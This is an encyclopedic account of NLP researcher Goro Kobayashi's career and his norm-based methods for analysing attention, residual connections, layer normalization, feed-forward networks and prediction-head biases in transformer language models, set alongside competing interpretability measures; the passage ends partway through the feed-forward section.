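# Goro Kobayashi: career and research on the internal workings of transformer language models

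## Kobayashi's career, and the parts of a transformer

Goro Kobayashi (小林悟郎) is a Japanese researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He studies the internal workings of transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. As the text passes through the network, each token's vector takes in information from the others. Many researchers measure how much each token contributes by looking at the attention weights, the shares between 0 and 1 that one token gives to the others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argued that the weight is only one of two factors. The weight multiplies a vector, so even a large weight adds almost nothing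 if the vector is very short. Kobayashi became known for the resulting method, which measures a token's contribution by the length of the vector it adds.

### Degrees and posts

According to his own page, Kobayashi took all three of his degrees at Tohoku University in Sendai. He studied electrical, information and physics engineering as an undergraduate from April 2016 to March 2020, advised by Kentaro Inui. He then took a master's in information science (2020 to 2022) and a doctorate in the same graduate school (April 2022 to March 2025). Throughout the doctorate he held a DC1 fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public body that funds academic research. His fellowship project was on how models acquire general-purpose representations of language. When the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (2025) later gave him a prize, it described the theme of his doctoral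 research as elucidating the internal mechanisms of transformer language models, which is not necessarily the title of his thesis.

He also held three part-time jobs as a doctoral student. From April 2022 to March 2025 he worked in the Natural Language Understanding Team at RIKEN AIP, the artificial intelligence centre of Japan's national research institute. From September 2022 to March 2025 he was a contractor for the company zero to one, on a project to build a simulated patient for medical students' practical examinations. From October 2023 to December 2024 he worked for Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, which placed him with its subsidiary Preferred Elements. There he researched instruction tuning, which meant training a Japanese language model to do what a user asks.

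That last job led to a permanent one at Preferred Networks, where Kobayashi has been an engineer since April 2025. He is on the team responsible for post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that has already learned from raw text into a usable assistant. In July 2025 he also became a visiting researcher at Tohoku's Center for Language AI Research, to study attention sinks (tokens, usually the first in a text, that receive heavy attention whatever they mean) and outliers (extreme values inside the network). He still listed both posts as current in April 2026. In August 2026 Tohoku NLP Group announced a paper on attention sinks for EMNLP 2026, a leading conference in the field, with Kobayashi as last author, a position that by custom often goes to a project's senior member.

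It is easy to confuse Goro Kobayashi with Sosuke Kobayashi (小林颯介), who works in the same field and has been at the same two institutions. *Transformerを多層にする際の勾配消失問題と解決法について* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training very deep transformers, lists Sosuke Kobayashi's affiliations as Preferred Networks and Tohoku. Both men have written papers with Yokoi and Inui, so telling them apart requires at least a surname and an initial.

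### Collaborators

Kobayashi wrote nearly all of his main papers with the same three coauthors. Inui, his advisor, was at Tohoku and RIKEN when the work began. By March 2024 Inui had added an affiliation with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. *算術推論問題における自己回帰型言語モデルの内部機序*, a paper by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues on how models do arithmetic, lists it as Inui's first affiliation. A poster, *Natural Language Understanding Team* (Inui, 2026), shows that Inui still led the RIKEN team in March 2026.

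Tatsuki Kuribayashi, who was a little ahead of Kobayashi at Tohoku, finished a doctorate there in 2022 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. The biography in Underline's *Tatsuki Kuribayashi* describes an interest in whether the techniques engineers use to improve language models also make them more plausible as models of human language processing. Kuribayashi, too, had moved to MBZUAI by March 2024.

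Sho Yokoi came to Tohoku from Kyoto University and took a master's and a doctorate under Inui, according to Yokoi (2024), *「確率的なオウム」にできること、またそれがなぜできるのかについて*, a talk about what "stochastic parrots" can do. Yokoi received the doctorate in March 2020 and next became an assistant professor at Tohoku, a post that appears in researchmap's *Sho Yokoi*. Yokoi is now an associate professor at the Center for Language AI Research, according to Tohoku University's *Details of the Researcher*, and also runs a project on the geometry of meaning at the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics. Yokoi's interests may be relevant to Kobayashi's method. In the talk, Yokoi describes a research programme on why word meanings appear as geometric properties of word vectors, and Yokoi's publications from 2020 include a way of comparing texts that splits each word's vector into its length and its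 direction. Kobayashi's papers from the same year also examine the length of vectors, in this case inside a transformer.

### Honours and service

Kobayashi was in the last month of his bachelor's degree when Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing gave its best paper award to the first version of the work on vector length, which was written in Japanese. Kobayashi himself reports the selection figures below.

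| Date | Honour | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Best Paper Award, annual meeting of the Association for Natural Language Processing | 2 of 396 |
| March 2021 | Young Researcher Encouragement Award, same meeting | 11 of 247 |
| March 2022 | Special Committee Award, same meeting | 16 of 365 |
| March 2022 | Dean's Award, Tohoku Graduate School of Information Sciences | 2 of 143 |
| August 2022 | Encouragement Award, symposium of YANS, the young researchers' association in the field | 10 of 68 |
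| July 2023 | Best paper, ACL Student Research Workshop (first author Mengyu Ye) | 4 of 50 |
| March 2025 | Ikushi Prize | 19 of 177 |

The Ikushi Prize is the award that people outside the field would recognise. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science created it with money that the then emperor gave in 2009 to support young researchers, and it is open to doctoral students in every discipline. Kobayashi's fellow winners included one student who researched why cats respond to silver vine and another who researched carpet weaving among Uzbek herders. Each winner receives 1.1 million yen. The ratio of 19 to 177 understates the competition, as Kobayashi points out, because universities and learned societies first choose whom to nominate. In the same month, Tohoku gave him its president's award, which goes to Ikushi Prize winners, and he spoke at the degree ceremony on behalf of all the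 university's master's and doctoral graduates.

His service to the field is typical for his career stage. He has reviewed for the conferences ACL and EMNLP and for two Japanese journals, judged awards at the association's annual meeting every year from 2022 to 2026, chaired sessions there in 2024 and 2026, and served on the YANS organising committee in 2023 and 2024.

### Talks and stated aims

Kobayashi has explained his research to wider audiences at least three times. On 7 February 2024 he spoke at the NLP Colloquium, a Japanese seminar series, in a talk whose title translates as "Understanding transformer language models from their internal behaviour" (Tohoku NLP Group, *Talk at NLP Colloquium*, 2024). He presented the main findings of three papers, one on attention, one on the residual connection and layer normalization, and one on the feed-forward network (Kobayashi, 2024). On 30 October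 2024 he taught in the session "Analysis and Theory of LLMs" of a University of Tokyo course on large language models (Tohoku NLP Group, *Lecture at Large Language Models 2024 Course*, 2024). On 10 March 2025, at the association's annual meeting in Nagasaki, he gave a ninety-minute tutorial on the internal mechanisms of language models with Yokoi and Benjamin Heinzerling, a researcher at RIKEN and Tohoku (RIKEN AIP, 2025).

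Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022) write in *Transformerにおけるフィードフォワードネットの作用* that people analyse transformers to find out why they succeed and to make them perform better. In the ethics statement of its 2021 paper, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, the group writes that such methods may also help to explain biased behaviour in models. Kobayashi worked part-time in a RIKEN team whose poster for that period, *Natural Language Understanding Team* (Inui, 2025), presents a mechanistic understanding of generative AI as necessary for safety, fairness and trustworthiness. That view is the team's and should not be attributed to Kobayashi, whose own page contains no statement on AI safety or governance.

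### One token's vector through a transformer

Kobayashi's papers analyze the transformer one part at a time. To process the word "bank" in the sentence "She paid the cash into the bank", the model first looks up a stored vector for the token and combines it with information about the token's position. In the standard version of BERT and the smallest GPT-2, the two models that appear most often in this research, the vector has 768 numbers. The vector then passes through twelve layers in these models, and each layer has the same structure and updates the vector.

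The first part of a layer is **attention**, the only part in which tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the layer compares its query with the key of every token "bank" can draw on, including itself. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives a score called a dot product. The layer divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key, to keep the scores in a reasonable range. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that sum to 1, called attention weights. It does this by raising the constant e to each score and dividing by the total. For three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

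The layer then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds the results together, and passes the sum through one more learned matrix. For a token *i*, in symbols:

yᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)) W + b

Here xⱼ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, v(xⱼ) is its value vector, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, W is the last matrix and b is a constant vector called a bias. So the output is a sum with one term per token, plus a constant. Almost all of Kobayashi's method relies on this structure. Each layer runs twelve such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs.

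The **residual connection** then adds the vector for "bank" from before attention to the vector that attention produced. The earlier vector is added in full, however small the attention weight from "bank" to itself. Anyone who looks only at attention weights will miss this contribution.

**Layer normalization** subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. BERT follows the original design and normalizes after the residual addition, while GPT-2 normalizes before attention. Takase and colleagues found that very deep networks of the original design are unstable to train because layer normalization weakens the training signal as it passes back through the layers. They also found that the GPT-2 design was easier to train but performed worse, and that one extra residual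 connection was enough to make the original design trainable at depth.

The second half of the layer is the **feed-forward network**, which works on the vector of "bank" alone. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a curved function that pushes most negative values close to zero, and shrinks the result back to 768. This half also has a second residual connection and a second layer normalization. The feed-forward network contains about two thirds of a layer's learned numbers. Its two matrices have about 4.7 million entries, compared with 2.4 million for the four in attention. In 2022, Kobayashi and colleagues complained that most analyses still concentrated on attention and ignored the other parts, especially the feed-forward network. The neglect is understandable, since a component that handles each token separately seems not to affect how tokens mix. The curved function also prevents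 the network's output from splitting neatly into one term per token, as the output of attention does.

After the last layer, the vector goes to the **prediction head**, which scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing the vector with a stored vector for that token. The vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens in the English BERT and 50,000 in GPT-2. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

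Those probabilities describe different things in different models. Google trained BERT, released in 2018, to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. It is a *masked* language model, better suited to analysing text than to writing it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word, so it can write text one token at a time. Both are tiny by the standards of 2026, but today's chatbots descend from the GPT-2 line and keep its general design, with changes of detail in nearly every part.

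The two training tasks also affect which tokens attention can use. In BERT, every token can take in information from every other, so "She" can take in information from "bank" seven words into the sentence. GPT-2 must not have access to the words it is trained to predict, so its layers set the weight of all later tokens to zero. The first token of a text can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1 in every head, while every later token can also attend to the first.

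## 2019 to 2020: measuring attention by the length of vectors

### Large weights with little effect

Before 2020, most researchers treated a token's attention weight as a measure of its importance, and this often worked. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT-base, a model that had not been trained on labelled grammar. In one head, direct objects gave their largest weight to the right verb 86.8% of the time. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy.

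BERT's input has a separator token, SEP, at the end of each passage. The token has no meaning of its own, yet it received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Most of the inputs were 128 tokens long with two separators, so an even spread would have given the pair about 1/64 of the attention.

Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator gathers a summary of the passage for use by other tokens. A summary would have to draw on the whole passage, but over 90% of the separators' attention went to themselves and each other. When a head's speciality did not apply to a token, that token's attention tended to go to the separator. In the direct-object head, for instance, this was true of most words that were not nouns. Clark and colleagues suggested that the separator works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. To test this, they computed gradients,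 which measure how much BERT's prediction error would change if a single attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for the separator were very small.

The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives several other reasons to distrust attention weights, including Jain and Wallace's finding that the weights mostly fail to give meaningful explanations of a model's predictions. None of these reasons explained how a token could receive most of the weight but have almost no effect.

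### The second factor

Kobayashi's explanation first appeared in March 2020, in the four-page Japanese paper that won him his first award. He wrote it with Kuribayashi, Yokoi, Jun Suzuki and Inui. The English version, *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, appeared at EMNLP that November, without Suzuki as an author. It uses the same method and adds the experiments on word frequency and translation.

The method rearranges the formula for attention given in the previous section. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the last matrix can move inside the sum:

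yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) + b_O, where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here W_V and b_V are the matrix and bias that produce the value vector, and W_O and b_O are the last matrix and its bias. The computation is unchanged, but the formula now shows that token *j* adds the vector αᵢⱼf(xⱼ) to token *i*. Kobayashi and his coauthors measured the token's contribution by the Euclidean length of this vector, ‖αᵢⱼf(xⱼ)‖.

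Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and its transformed vector f(x) has length 0.5, so its weighted vector has length 0.4. Another token has a weight of only 0.2, but its transformed vector has length 4, so its weighted vector has length 0.8. The first token is four times as important as the second when measured by weight, but half as important when measured by the length of the weighted vector.

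The analysis leaves out b_O because a constant vector carries no information about how tokens interact. To measure a whole layer, it adds up a token's vectors from all the heads before taking the length, so vectors pointing in opposite directions offset each other.

### What the lengths showed in BERT

The new method would be unnecessary if all transformed vectors had roughly the same length, because the weights would then be a good enough guide, so the group measured how much the lengths varied. They ran BERT-base on 992 sequences released by Clark and colleagues. Each sequence consisted of two consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs, and the average length was 122 tokens. Within a head, the coefficient of variation of ‖f(x)‖ (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.22, so a vector can easily be a fifth longer or shorter than average. The Japanese paper had given 0.34, apparently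 because it pooled all the heads, and some heads produce longer vectors than others.

Most of this spread comes from the transformation f. The vectors that enter a layer vary less, with a coefficient of 0.12, probably because layer normalization has just evened them out. The matrices in f then stretch some directions more than others, by a factor of at least 1.8 in each head the group sampled.

A random spread of a fifth would not overturn many conclusions, but the separator's spread was far from random. Its weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69 (on a scale from −1 to 1), so the heads that gave it the most weight tended to make its vector short. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token that opens every input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for everything else. Measured by length, the special tokens and punctuation contributed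 little in most layers, although they received more than half of the weight from layer 5 on.

This supports the no-op reading and supplies a mechanism for it. A head's weights must sum to 1, so it cannot give every token a weight near zero. It can get almost the same effect by putting the weight on a token whose transformed vector is close to zero. The Japanese paper compares such tokens to a rubbish bin for attention. The same pattern later appeared in much larger models, where it is known as attention sinks. Maruta and Matsuzaki (2024) traced it in some of BERT's layers to a few coordinates with extreme values.

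The new result is not entirely independent of the old one, however. Changing the weight α in the formula above changes the output by f(x) times that amount, so a short f(x) by itself tends to produce a small gradient. The small gradients that Clark and colleagues found were in effect an indirect sign of the short vectors. The advance in 2020 was to explain where the small gradients came from, using a measure that works for every token.

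The lengths also varied with word frequency. The group ranked words from most to least common and found that rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of the transformed vector but at only 0.06 with the attention weight. Rare words therefore tend to have longer vectors and, at equal weight, contribute more than common ones. The weights alone would suggest that BERT's attention ignores frequency. The separator may just be the extreme case of this pattern, since it occurs in every input.

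### Word alignment in translation

It is easy to believe that a meaningless token has a short vector, but harder to show that length is the better measure for ordinary words, because nobody knows the true contribution of each word inside BERT. Translation comes closer to providing known correct answers, through a task called word alignment. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) defines this task as finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. People can mark the correct matches by hand.

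The group trained a transformer to translate German into English on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, and tested it on 508 pairs with hand-marked alignments. The transformer's encoder turns the German sentence into vectors, and its decoder writes the English one token at a time, using attention to draw on those vectors. The group matched each English word to a German word in two ways, by the largest attention weight and by the longest vector αf(x), and compared both sets of matches with the hand-marked alignments.

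There are two ways to do this, because at each step the decoder receives the English word it has just written and predicts the next one. Suppose it has written "a" and is about to write "student", from the German "ein Schüler". The attention at this step can be assigned to the output word, "student", or to the input word, "a". The group found that the early layers concentrate on "ein", the match for the input word, and the later layers on "Schüler", the match for the output word. It tried both settings, and the table gives the alignment error rate, averaged over five training runs, where lower is better.

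| How the German word was chosen | Aligned with output word | Aligned with input word |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Longest vector, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Longest vector, layer with the longest vectors on average | 83.0 | 25.0 |

Vector length produced more accurate alignments than attention weight in both settings. With an error rate of 25.0, it also did better than fast_align (28.4), a standard statistical alignment program, but worse than GIZA++ (21.0), an older program that, according to Li, remained the best available well into the 2010s. With eight heads per layer instead of four, the gap was wider, with error rates of 38.7 for weight and 26.3 for length.

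Finding the best layer requires the human answers, so it would be useful if the layer with the longest vectors were reliably the best. This holds for input words, where the rule picks layer 2, which scores 25.0. For output words, the same rule scores 83.0, an almost useless alignment. Kobayashi and his coauthors left the reason to future work, but their own observation about early and late layers suggests one. The average length of a layer's vectors does not depend on whether German words are matched to the input or the output word, so the rule picks layer 2 both times. Layer 2 matches German words to the input word, so its answers are all one step out when scored against the output word.

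Even with input words, the rule is less reliable for single heads. The head with the longest vectors scored between 23.6 and 25.7 in four of the five runs, but 77.5 in the fifth.

### How much of the gain was due to length?

Most of the improvement in the table comes from switching from output to input words, which cuts the error of the plain weights by 17.9 points. Switching from weights to lengths then cuts it by another 4.8. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) found the same shift independently and presented it at the same conference, in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*. They point out that the decoder computes its attention before it selects an output word. If two translations diverge at that step, both new words get the same alignment, and one of them may well be wrong. With the shift and a way of choosing layers that needs no human answers, they reached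 an error of 20.9 from German to English using weights alone. This shows that weights were much better than their reputation suggested, but not that they beat lengths, because the training set-up was different.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) made a closer comparison in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, building on the same German-to-English experiment. They found that the marker for the end of the German sentence had value vectors of almost zero length in every head, though in one of five training runs the final full stop had taken over that role. When they set the weights on these two tokens to zero and picked the largest remaining weight, the error fell to 23.5, slightly better than the 25.0 from vector lengths.

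In this experiment, length seems to have helped mainly by discounting one or two empty tokens, which anyone can do by hand after learning which tokens they are. This is a more modest achievement than a better measure of every word's contribution, but it has some value because length identifies the empty token automatically, even when a different token fills that role in another training run.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also explain what the no-op is for. The decoder adds the output of attention to what it already has from the English written so far, so putting weight on an empty German token makes the next word depend more on the English. This is sensible when predicting "gentlemen" after "ladies and". In their data, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words gave most of their attention to the end marker or the final full stop, compared with 6.8% of numbers.

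### Effective attention and gradients

Brunner, Liu and colleagues had corrected the weights for what happens to the vectors before Kobayashi's group did. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), they showed that the weights are often not unique. Each head in BERT-base works with value vectors of 64 numbers, so at most 64 of them can be linearly independent. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some weighted combinations of the transformed vectors add up to zero, and adding the coefficients of such a combination to the attention weights does not change the output. For a text of 128 tokens, there are at least 64 independent ways to do this, or at least 63 if the weights must still sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect and called the remainder *effective attention*. This removed the separator's peak in the middle layers, as measuring vector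 lengths also does.

The two methods give similar results for the separator but correct for different things. Effective attention removes only the part of the weights that cancels exactly. In a text of 64 tokens or fewer, there is usually nothing to remove, so a separator with a weight of 0.8 and a tiny vector keeps that weight. Measuring vector length reveals the separator's small contribution at any text length, but it does not solve the problem that Brunner and colleagues raised. If a different set of weights would give the same output, it would also give different lengths, and we cannot identify the right set from the output alone. This problem matters less if one only wants to describe the computation the model actually performed, because those weights are known.

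Later work refined the idea of effective attention. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative set of weights only if the head could have produced it. Brunner and colleagues' corrected weights do not always sum to 1, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) changes the projection so that they still do.

Gradients were the other main rival. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, had used them to extract alignments, averaging over many slightly noisy copies of the input because a single gradient was too erratic. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, this method scored 36.4 from German to English. Kobayashi and his coauthors object that a gradient, like an attention weight, ignores the size of the vector it applies to. If b = ka, the gradient of b with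 respect to a is k, however large a is. This objection applies to plain gradients, but not to some common variants that multiply the gradient by the input. Gradients also have the advantage that they can measure effects on the model's final prediction, whereas ‖αf(x)‖ describes a single step inside one layer.

### The objection about direction

The method's most serious weakness is that it ignores the direction of the vectors. If three tokens add the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the first two cancel and the output equals the third. But the method gives the third token only a seventh of the credit, because the vectors' lengths are 3, 3 and 1.

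In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) objected that the 2021 form of the method, which also counts the residual connection and layer normalization, ignores the direction of vectors. They found that the vectors being added point in widely different directions, especially in the early layers, so direction should matter. They also objected to Euclidean length because it squares every entry, so the few coordinates with extreme values in these models can dominate the result.

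Their alternative measures how close each added vector is to the finished output, using the sum of the absolute differences between entries (the Manhattan distance). A token's score is the output's length, measured the same way, minus this distance, or zero if the result is negative. Each score is then divided by the total so that the scores sum to 1. In the example, the output has length 1. The first two vectors are each at a distance of 4 from it and score 0, while the third is at distance 0 and scores 1.

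To compare the measures, they combined the scores across all layers, deleted the words ranked most important, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. A bigger fall means the method had found words the model relied on. When both measures used Euclidean distance, the average fall for BERT on short film reviews was 0.134 with vector lengths and 0.300 with closeness to the output. Closeness produced the larger fall on all four datasets and all three models tested. Switching to Manhattan distance raised the figure only to 0.317, so most of the gain came from accounting for direction. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) then extended the approach to translation in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, tracking both the source sentence and the translation so far.

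These are large differences, and the newer measure is clearly better for explaining a whole model's prediction. Length may still be the right measure within one attention layer, because ‖αf(x)‖ is exactly the distance the attention output would move if one deleted that token's term and left the others alone. In the example, deleting the first vector would shift the output from (0, 1) to (−3, 1), yet closeness gives that token no credit. Length measures how much the result depends on a term, while closeness measures how much the term resembles the result. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) later measured dependence more directly by setting a token's value vector to zero and recording how much the output of the whole layer changes, including the feed-forward network.

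## 2021 to 2024: from attention to the whole transformer

The 2020 method covers only attention. Between 2021 and 2024, Kobayashi was first author of three papers, again with Kuribayashi, Yokoi and Inui, that extended the analysis to the rest of the layer and to the prediction head.

### Splitting the attention block

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) started with the attention block, which consists of attention and the residual connection and layer normalization around it. Norm-based analysis requires an output that is a sum of vectors, one for each input token. Attention's output already has this form, and the residual connection only adds a vector for the token that the layer is updating. Layer normalization looks harder to split because it divides by a standard deviation, and the standard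 deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations.

The group's solution is to compute the standard deviation once, from the complete vector, and divide every token's part by that same number. The mean causes no trouble, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If y = Σⱼ yⱼ is the vector that enters layer normalization, then

LN(y) = Σⱼ ((yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ + β

Here m is the mean of a vector's entries, s(y) is the standard deviation of the complete vector's entries, γ is the learned factors, β is the learned bias, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

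Suppose two tokens contribute (4, 0) and (2, 2). The sum is (6, 2), with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so normalization without γ and β gives (1, −1). The split assigns (1, −1) to the first token and (0, 0) to the second. Subtracting the mean removes the second vector completely because its entries are equal, even though it was not especially short.

The parts add up exactly to the block's output. They do not show what the output would be without one of the tokens, because removing a token would also change s(y).

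### The context-mixing ratio

The group used this split to measure how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. They added up the parts from all the other tokens and took the length of the resulting vector. They also took the length of the token's own part, which combines its attention to itself with the residual connection. The context-mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of the two. If the first length is 1 and the second is 4, the ratio is 1/5.

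The table gives the average ratio as a percentage, for the same Wikipedia passages as in 2020. RoBERTa is a later masked language model with nearly the same design as BERT.

| How the ratio was computed | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with half the total reserved for the residual connection | 48.6 | 47.9 |
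| Vector lengths, attention and residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Vector lengths, whole attention block | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The third row assumes, as Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema did in 2020, that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. This caps the ratio at 50%, and the measured values are less than half of that. The result also varied little across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, which averaged 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

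A low mixing ratio in each layer can still add up to a lot of mixing across the whole model. By a rough calculation, if each of BERT-base's twelve layers kept 81.2% of a token's own information, about 8% would be left at the end. Models with fewer layers mix more in each one. The mixing ratio averages 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny and 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large.

The ratio also varies between tokens. In the middle and later layers, it is 19–30% for the mask token, which replaces each hidden word during BERT's training, compared with 15–20% for tokens in general. This difference makes sense because the mask token has no content of its own, so the model has to fill it from context.

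### Why attention contributes so little

A ratio of 22.3% means that the context's part is typically less than a third as long as the token's own. Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, the matrices inside attention shrink vectors. They would multiply a random input's length by about 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. Second, attention gives its largest weights to tokens with short transformed vectors, the pattern found in 2020.

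The first reason explains very little. If attention only multiplied lengths by 0.88, the ratio would fall from 50% to about 47%. In RoBERTa-base the factor is 1.30, so the matrices lengthen vectors, yet its mixing ratio is lower than BERT's. The second reason must matter more, and averaging probably contributes too, since the average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length. Layer normalization then lowers the ratio further, from 22.3% to 18.8%, because its learned factors shrink attention's part more than the residual part.

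The group connects this to earlier studies in which several teams removed the learned patterns of many attention heads, or replaced them with uniform weights, with almost no loss of performance. Those results are less surprising if attention contributes little to each new vector. However, this explanation does not fit one of the group's own examples, a study in which uniform attention in BERT's early layers made the model better at matching human brain activity, because the mixing ratio is highest in those layers. A short vector can also carry essential information, so the ratio alone is not enough to identify which heads can be removed.

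The paper's finding on word frequency is weaker. In BERT-base, common words took in more context and rare words kept more of their own information. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its mixing ratio was −0.54, but it averaged −0.36 across the 25 retrained versions of the model. The correlation was −0.71 in BERT-large, −0.02 in BERT-medium, and positive in the three smaller models, reaching 0.42. The group suggests that only larger models have the capacity to learn this behaviour.

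### A problem with stopping halfway through a layer

The 2021 method stops after the first of a layer's two normalizations. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) found that this is a bad place to stop. They added the second residual connection and second normalization, but not the feed-forward network, and combined the layers by multiplying their tables of token-to-token contributions. They compared the resulting ranking of input words with a gradient-based ranking for a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

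| What the measure includes | Rank correlation with gradients |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.44 |
| … and the residual connection | 0.73 |
| … and the first normalization | −0.21 |
| … and the second normalization (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Gradients are an imperfect guide to importance, but a fall from 0.73 to −0.21 is too large to ignore. Modarressi and colleagues traced it to a few coordinates where the learned factors of the two normalizations are extreme in opposite directions, so the second normalization largely undoes the effect of the first. A measurement taken between them includes the distortion but not the correction.

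This does not undermine the main result of 2021, because adding the first normalization barely changed the average mixing ratio. The ranking of individual tokens is much less certain. The frequency result may also be affected, since the correlation without normalization is −0.84 rather than −0.54 in BERT-base, and −0.41 rather than almost zero in BERT-medium.

Hosein Mohebbi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a grammar test in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the cue word "pictures" determines that the missing word is "do" rather than "does". BERT gets such cases right 96% of the time, so it must be using the cue word somewhere. Attention weights assigned cue words even less importance than random scores would. The 2020 vector lengths did better, but the 2021 measure for the whole attention block made BERT appear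 unable to use the cue words.

That failure is partly due to the scoring, because the scores for each sentence sum to 1 and the 2021 measure gives most of the total to the masked token, through the residual connection. But Mohebbi and colleagues also compared the methods by ranking alone, which largely avoids this problem, and their own method, Value Zeroing, still performed better.

Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The token's score is the cosine distance between the layer's original and new outputs. This distance reflects only the change in direction, whereas norm-based analysis uses vector length and ignores direction. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used the method to trace which words in a sentence shape a model's representation of a target word.

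### Word frequency in the prediction head

The second paper moved to the end of the model. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the bias parameters of the prediction head, which add the same amount to a word's score whatever the context. BERT has a list with one such number for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 has no list, but its last layer normalization adds a constant vector β just before the model compares the result with each token's stored vector e. The score is therefore

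(h + β) · e = h · e + β · e

where h is the part that depends on the text. The second term is a fixed bonus or penalty for each word.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so changing the difference between two words' scores by a fixed amount multiplies their relative odds by a fixed factor. If the bias adds 2 to the score of "the" and subtracts 1 from that of "feline", it multiplies the odds of "the" relative to "feline" by about 20 in every context. The group found that these biases contribute significantly to matching the predictions of BERT and GPT-2 to how often words occur in a corpus.

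There is a good statistical reason for a model to work this way. By Bayes' rule,

log P(word | context) = log P(word) + log P(context | word) − log P(context)

The first term on the right is the logarithm of the word's overall frequency, which is the same in every context, so a bias can supply it. The last term is the same for every word, so it does not affect the choice between words.

The group compares this to logit adjustment, a technique for training classifiers when some categories have far more examples than others. In one version, engineers add a frequency term to the scores during training and remove it afterwards, so that the remaining scores do not favour common categories. A language model seems to learn a similar term without anyone building it in.

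If so, weakening the bias should make a model choose rarer words. In the example above, halving the bias reduces the factor from about 20 to 4.5. The group tried this in text generation, and in one setting the text became more diverse without losing quality. The change needs no retraining because it only rescales numbers the model already has. But fluent text does contain many common words, so this result does not mean that the bias is a flaw or that removing all of it would help.

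### Splitting the feed-forward network

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to the feed-forward network in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. They first posted the paper in February 2023, and it became a spotlight paper at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The feed-forward network doesn't combine tokens itself, but attention has already mixed other tokens into each vector it receives, so the network can strengthen one token's part of the mixture and weaken another's.

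The obstacle is the network's activation, the nonlinear function between its two matrices. ReLU, a simple activation, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to one entry of ReLU's input. The network adds them first, so the output is ReLU(2) = 2. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Because the separate results don't add up to the actual output, their lengths are not a valid measure of each token's contribution.

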